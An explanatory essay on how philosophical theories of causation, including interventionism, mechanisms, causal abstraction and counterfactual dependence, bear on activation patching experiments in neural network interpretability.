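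A patch affects the output only through the vector it replaces, because the code changes nothing else, but it may not act only through a particular concept the vector encodes, such as "the answer is Mary". Suppose a head's output contains two numbers, n for the name and p for its position in the sentence, and the logit difference is 2n + p. Both numbers are 1 on the clean prompt and −1 on a corrupted prompt that changes the answer and its position. Replacing the head's whole output on the corrupted prompt with its output on the clean prompt raises the logit difference from −3 to 3. The name accounts for 4 of those 6 points, and the position accounts for the other 2.

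The experimenter's choice of donor prompt matters for the independence condition when results are compared across prompts. It causes no problem on a single prompt, because everything outside the patch starts out the same with and without it. But suppose a researcher patches donor A only into short sentences and donor B only into long ones, and the patched logit differences average 3 and 1. Donor A seems to increase the model's preference for the right name more than donor B does. If the unpatched averages were 3.5 and 1.5, however, both donors lowered the logit difference by 0.5, and the gap of 2 came from the sentences. Subtracting each prompt's unpatched logit difference corrects the comparison here. If sentence length also changes how strongly the later layers respond to a patch, the researcher needs to try both donors on both kinds of sentence.

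A patch is very close to an ideal intervention on a vector, but an explanation such as "the model tracks which name is repeated" does not mention a vector.

### Concepts and the activations that realise them

An intervention on X to test its effect on Y is fat-handed if it also changes something else that affects Y. Every intervention on a concept in a network may seem fat-handed, because changing the concept requires changing activations, which themselves affect the output.

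Philosophers have argued about the same problem in connection with minds and brains. Many of them hold that mental states supervene on brain states without being identical to them, meaning that a mental state can't change unless the brain state does. In *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, Baumgartner shows that this view conflicts with Woodward's 2003 definitions. With a concept in place of a mental state, and activations in place of a brain state, the argument is:

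1. Nobody can change the concept without changing the activations that realise it.
2. The activations affect the output. They don't do so by way of the concept, because the concept and the activations are not cause and effect.
3. An ideal intervention on the concept has to be independent of anything that affects the output by another route, which includes the activations.
4. So an ideal intervention on the concept is impossible, and the concept has no effect on the output.

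Baumgartner doesn't believe the conclusion about minds. He thinks scientists should settle what mental states cause, and that an argument that settles it without empirical evidence must have a faulty premise. In his view, either Woodward's definitions are too strict or mental states are not distinct from brain states.

Baumgartner's *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* shows that it is too permissive to leave the activations out of the list of variables and require an intervention to be independent only of the variables on the list. By that standard, an experimenter who checks the air pressure before setting a barometer would be performing a proper intervention as long as air pressure was not listed, and we would have to conclude that barometers cause storms.

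Woodward amended his account in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (posted 2011, published 2015), arguing that critics hold the wrong things fixed. In Baumgartner's reconstruction, the amended conditions allow an intervention on X to affect Y through X or through any variable that X depends on non-causally, by supervenience or by definition. An experimenter who tests X should hold other causes fixed but let the variables that realise X change. In *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022), Woodward again rejects the demand that an intervention leave the lower-level variables unchanged.

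The amendment fits scientific practice. Researchers don't test the effect of total cholesterol while holding both LDL and HDL fixed, because the total couldn't then change. Similarly, a doctor testing a drug can't give it to patients while keeping the chemicals they swallow the same, but researchers don't conclude from this that the drug has no effect.

Baumgartner replies that cholesterol is a special case because total cholesterol is just the sum of its parts, whereas the philosophers in this debate insist that mental states are something more than brain states. This reply matters less for networks, where researchers can define a concept by a formula. If "the name variable" means the value of n in the example above, it relates to the activation exactly as a total relates to its parts. The reply is stronger against claims such as "the model believes that Mary is the answer", because nobody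 has a formula for them.

The amendment leaves two difficulties for patching. First, it exempts too many effects if researchers apply it to the whole vector. The name depends on the head's output, so an effect that travels through that output seems to be exempt, including the 2 points that came from the position. To avoid this, researchers have to specify which part of the output realises the name and check that the patch changes only that part. Second, the amendment permits the activations to change without specifying how. Lowering total cholesterol can mean lowering LDL or HDL, which have different effects, and two activations that both count as "Mary" may also have different effects.

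### Parts of a mechanism

Some philosophers would say that head 9.9 is part of the process of naming Mary, and that being a part is different from being a cause. The usual test for parts comes from the philosopher Carl Craver. A component belongs to a mechanism if intervening on the component changes the behaviour of the whole, and intervening on the whole changes the component. Baumgartner and Gebharter's *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* illustrates this with the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Touching the plant releases potassium ions in certain cells, and a chemical that blocks the ions' movement interferes with the folding by acting on a component.

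They argue that passing both tests isn't enough evidence that the ions are part of the folding. They add that interventions on the whole should also be fat-handed, which roughly means nobody can find a way to change the whole without directly changing some of its parts. If researchers keep failing, the best explanation is that those parts make up the whole.

Researchers can run a similar pair of tests on a network. They can change the prompt to alter the whole behaviour and see whether a component responds, and they can patch the component to see whether the behaviour changes. Requiring both effects excludes components that vary with the prompt but have no effect on the output, as well as dormant components, which affect the output when patched but never vary with the prompt.

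A direction can respond to the input, and change the output when patched, without carrying anything to the output in an ordinary run. Makelov and colleagues interpret a direction in their small network, which has three hidden values, this way. It combines a direction that responds to the input but doesn't affect the output with one that can affect the output but doesn't vary with the input.

### What a component can do and what it does

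The claim "Head 9.9 produces the name Mary" could mean that the head can make the model output "Mary", or that it is the reason the model outputs "Mary" on a particular prompt. Both are causal claims, but they require different experiments to test.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's definition of a causal effect makes the difference clear. The effect of changing X from x′ to x is

Y(x, B) − Y(x′, B)

where B is the state of everything else that affects Y. To learn what a component can do, a researcher can choose any B in which the component might have an effect. To learn what it does on a particular input, she has to use the B that occurs on that input.

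Backup components complicate this, because B changes in response to the patch. In a standard example from philosophy, one gunman shoots and kills a victim, while a second holds his fire but would have shot if the first had not. The first gunman clearly caused the death, even though the victim would have died without his shot. Woodward and others reach this verdict by combining two interventions. They hold the second gunman's behaviour fixed at not firing, as actually happened, and then change the first gunman's behaviour so that he doesn't fire either, in which case the victim lives.

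Geneticists test for redundancy in much the same way. If a second gene switches on whenever the first is inactive, they can keep the second off while they vary the first. Here is the same experiment on two imaginary heads, where the main head adds 2 to the logit difference and the backup head normally adds nothing.

| Main head | Backup head | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | 2 |
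| removed | free to respond | 1.7 |
| removed | held at its normal value | 0 |

Ordinary noising compares the first two rows and gives the main head a score of 0.3, which correctly measures the effect of deleting it. But only the third row shows that the main head supplied all 2 points in the ordinary run. The backup head supplied none, although it can supply 1.7. A denoising experiment that gave the backup head a score of 1.7 would correctly measure its ability but overstate its part in this answer.

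### Doubling the distance to the moon

On the most permissive view, any conceivable ideal intervention can support an explanation, even if the system could never be in the resulting state. The best argument for this view concerns the tides. The moon's gravity causes them, but there may be no physical way to change its pull without also affecting the oceans directly, since anything massive enough to move the moon would probably pull on them too. According to Woodward, this doesn't matter, because we can use Newton's theory to work out what would happen if only the moon's distance from the earth changed. For example, if the moon were twice as far away, its tidal force would be an eighth as strong.

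Some philosophers would drop even Woodward's conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account* describes Alexander Reutlinger's argument that we can imagine a small miracle giving X a new value and ask what follows. A patch is about as close to such a miracle as an experiment can get. The network's code also plays the role of Newton's theory, since it determines the output for any vector inserted.

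This is a good argument that patches into unnatural states have determinate causal effects, but a weaker argument that they explain ordinary behaviour. The moon's distance already varies by about a tenth every month, and the inverse-cube rule that predicts the tides at twice the distance also describes the tides we observe. We can't assume that a patched network works the same way as it does in ordinary runs, because the patched result can depend on a hidden pathway that ordinary runs never use.

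Makelov and colleagues' dormant number is an extreme case. It is always 0, but setting it to 1 would raise the output by 2, so it is a cause of the output by Woodward's definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly accepts that a gardener who fails to water a plant causes its death by omission. One could then truthfully say that the output is low partly because the dormant number stayed at 0, just as one could say that a plant died because no passing aircraft dropped water on it. Few people asking how the network works would want this explanation of its output, although someone worried about what an attacker could make the network do might.

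### Only states the model can enter

A stricter view is that only states the system can enter on its own reveal its mechanism. The best argument for this view comes from Liu and Chen's planted pathways, which let patches produce the predicted answers through a mechanism the model never uses in ordinary runs. The question of how a model normally produces the name "Mary" is about its ordinary operation, so it seems reasonable to admit only evidence from ordinary operation.

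Taken literally, though, this rule would forbid nearly all patching, because every patch that changes an activation violates positivity for that prompt. It would also forbid removing the main head while keeping the backup inactive, which is the experiment that properly measures the main head's contribution. That state may never occur naturally, because the backup responds when the main head is removed. Such states can still be informative, just as geneticists learn about normal development from combinations of inactive genes that may never occur in nature.

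A weaker, more defensible rule allows the patched state to be unnatural but requires the later layers to process it the same way they process natural states. For the two imaginary heads, the outputs must add up in the same way whether or not the backup is silent. A researcher can partly test this with Liu and Chen's clamping method. The rule also explains why the tides are a good example for the permissive view. Newton's law works the same way at both distances, so we can learn about the natural case from the unnatural one.

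### A higher-level model

Geiger and colleagues' theory of causal abstraction takes a different approach to explanation. On their account, a good explanation of a network is a simpler causal model that behaves in the same way under intervention. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed explanation is that it first computes S = a + b and then outputs S + c. To test this:

1. Choose the activations that are supposed to represent S.
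2. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3, where S is 3 and the output is 6.
3. Run it on 4, 5 and 6, where S is 9, and store those activations.
4. Patch them into the first run. The simple model predicts 9 + 3 = 12.

If the network had instead computed b + c in those activations, the patch would bring in 5 + 6 = 11, and the output would also be 1 + 11 = 12. This pair of inputs can't distinguish the two explanations. Changing the second input to 4, 5 and 7 distinguishes them, because the first explanation still predicts 12 but the other predicts 13. The simple model counts as an abstraction of the network if its predictions hold for all the inputs and interventions it covers.

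In general, let τ be the map from the network's activations to the variables of the simple model. The requirement is that two procedures agree:

τ(result of patching the network) = result of the matching intervention on the simple model

This condition addresses a difficulty that Woodward's amendment left open. If two different activations both count as S = 9, both must lead to the predicted output. If they led to different outputs, no single prediction could be right for both. This is the same as the epidemiologists' consistency condition, and a proposed concept in a network can fail it as total cholesterol does.

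The best argument for causal abstraction as a theory of explanation is that it specifies which details an explanation can leave out. For example, "the model stores the sum of the first two numbers" is useful because it covers many inputs and ignores activation differences that don't affect the answer. A list of what every vector does would be more complete, but nobody could use it to predict anything new without running the network.

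The main objection is that if unrestricted maps let almost any network fit almost any algorithm, agreement under intervention can't be enough to make an explanation good. The theory also doesn't rule out hidden pathways by itself, since a patch that works through one can still produce exactly the output that the simple model predicts.

Causal abstraction is therefore better suited to explaining how a model handles a whole class of inputs than to identifying which components were responsible for one answer. For example, in a redundant circuit where two heads each carry S and either is enough, patching both together could show that the network computes S, but not which head the output relied on.

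### Redundant causes and broken chains

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability researchers have adopted a theory of causation with known defects. Researchers usually decide whether a component matters by changing it and seeing whether the output changes. This tests for what philosophers call counterfactual dependence, which they have known for decades does not always match causation.

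One defect of the counterfactual test is that it misses causes when several are present and each is enough to produce the effect. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock and also without Billy's, so the test counts neither as a cause. Mueller describes how the same thing could happen with two neurons that act roughly as an OR gate, so that a search over single neurons finds neither.

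Mueller distinguishes this from pre-emption, where one cause prevents another from acting, as with the two gunmen. He says that simple ablations would find the cause that acted but miss the backup. However, if the backup compensates well enough, ablations can miss the cause that acted as well. GPT-2 small compensates so well for the loss of its Name Movers that a researcher with no other evidence could easily have missed both them and their backups.

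The other defect is that dependence isn't always transitive. A hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards them, and survives because they duck, but they don't survive because of the boulder. In a network, head A might raise the activity of head B by 2, and each unit of B's activity might raise the logit difference by 1. If A also lowers the logit difference by 2 through another route, the logit difference doesn't depend on A, even though it depends on B and B depends on A.

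Mueller cites conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern under which, if A causes B and B causes C, A also causes C. For example, this holds if A can bring about every value of B and B lies on every path from A to C. Single heads and neurons rarely meet these conditions because a transformer has so many routes around them. The whole residual stream between two layers lies on every path from earlier layers to later ones, but it is too large to interpret.

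This affects which features a circuit search finds. An earlier study had traced how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, continues a numbered list. The circuit it found included a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no features leading into it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that feature's activation instead of on the model's prediction. The new circuit ran from features for particular numbers, to features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. The original search had left these out because it kept only features with a large enough effect on the final prediction.

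Including every such local link isn't practical either. Mueller's new circuit also included features that respond to numbers inside citations. These features probably reflect the texts in the dataset more than how the model counts. Mueller recommends keeping some local links and using more varied data to filter out the incidental ones.

Because networks are continuous, even a partly redundant neuron usually changes the output a little, so a sensitive enough measurement should detect it. Mueller responds that researchers normally keep only components whose effects pass some threshold, which treats small effects as zero. He concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when several components push towards the same answer, their effects often add up.

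Mueller keeps the counterfactual approach to causation. Theories that define causes by regular association can't separate causes from correlations. Another theory defines causation as the transfer of a conserved quantity, such as energy or momentum, but it's hard to say what that quantity would be in a transformer. Mueller recommends patching in both directions and patching combinations of components. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the same advice for examples involving guns and genes. Mueller's objections therefore count strongly against inferring that a head did nothing because patching it changed nothing, but much less against interventions in general.

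### Averages and single runs

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, think that researchers often claim more than patching can support. They use Pearl's ladder of causation, which sorts causal questions into three levels. For a model that sometimes refuses harmful requests, the questions might be:

- **Association:** do certain activations tend to occur when the model refuses?
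- **Intervention:** does changing those activations change how often it refuses?
- **Counterfactual:** on this request, which the model complied with, would changing the activations have made it refuse?

Joshi and colleagues place activation patching at the level of intervention, where it supports claims about average effects over a set of prompts. A claim that a component was necessary for a particular answer belongs to the higher, counterfactual level. Evidence from a lower level generally can't answer a question from a higher one, so this claim needs a model of what stays fixed when the component changes.

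Medical researchers can't observe the same patient's outcome both with and without a drug, which seriously limits what they can learn from a trial. If a drug raises the recovery rate from 50% to 60%, it may have helped 10 patients in 100, or helped 30 and harmed 20, and the researchers can't tell which. A researcher who patches a network can tell, because she sees the outcome with and without the patch for every prompt and can count the answers that changed in each direction.

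Joshi and colleagues define the test for necessity as comparing the model's output on an input with its output on the same input when the component is set to zero. For a network, this is an ablation on one prompt. The network's own code specifies what stays fixed, and the prompt supplies everything else. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when patching gives the counterfactual answer, but it always does if the question is about a stated vector, a fixed prompt and the resulting logits.

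Their warning applies in at least two cases. One is when the model chooses its words at random. Suppose it refuses a request with probability 0.6, a patch raises this to 0.9, and the program decides each run by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and refusing if the number is below the relevant probability. In a run where the model complied, the number must have been above 0.6. If the researcher repeats such runs with the patch and the same random numbers, the model will refuse in 75% of them, because three quarters of the range from 0.6 to 1 lies below 0.9. If she draws new random numbers, it will refuse in 90%. The average effect of the patch is the same either way, but only the first procedure shows what would have happened in those runs, and it requires a record of the random numbers.

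The other case is a question about a concept, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised that the request was harmful. Even full access to the code can't answer this until someone specifies which activations amount to recognising harm and how the rest of the state would differ. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about steering, in which researchers add a vector to push a model towards refusal or politeness. The vector reliably changes the behaviour, but it may mix several concepts or rely on a shortcut, so control over refusal is not yet evidence that the model has a refusal variable. They suggest checking whether the vector works on new kinds of prompt, and whether its effects combine with the rest of the computation as a causal abstraction would predict.

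Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers to see how common such overstatements are, comparing the wording of each claim with the method behind it. About half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. The count depends on how strictly one reads ordinary terms. Joshi and colleagues treat "encodes" and "the circuit" as possible counterfactual claims, but acknowledge that such wording may only follow the field's conventions.

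Calling a set of components "the circuit" implies more than most patching experiments establish, and the missing evidence may concern alternative circuits rather than single runs. A researcher can show conclusively that replacing head 9.9's output on one prompt would have changed the answer. This settles a counterfactual question about that prompt, but it doesn't show whether another set of heads could have produced the same answer. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat uniqueness as a separate requirement, which has to be tested by comparing rival circuits.
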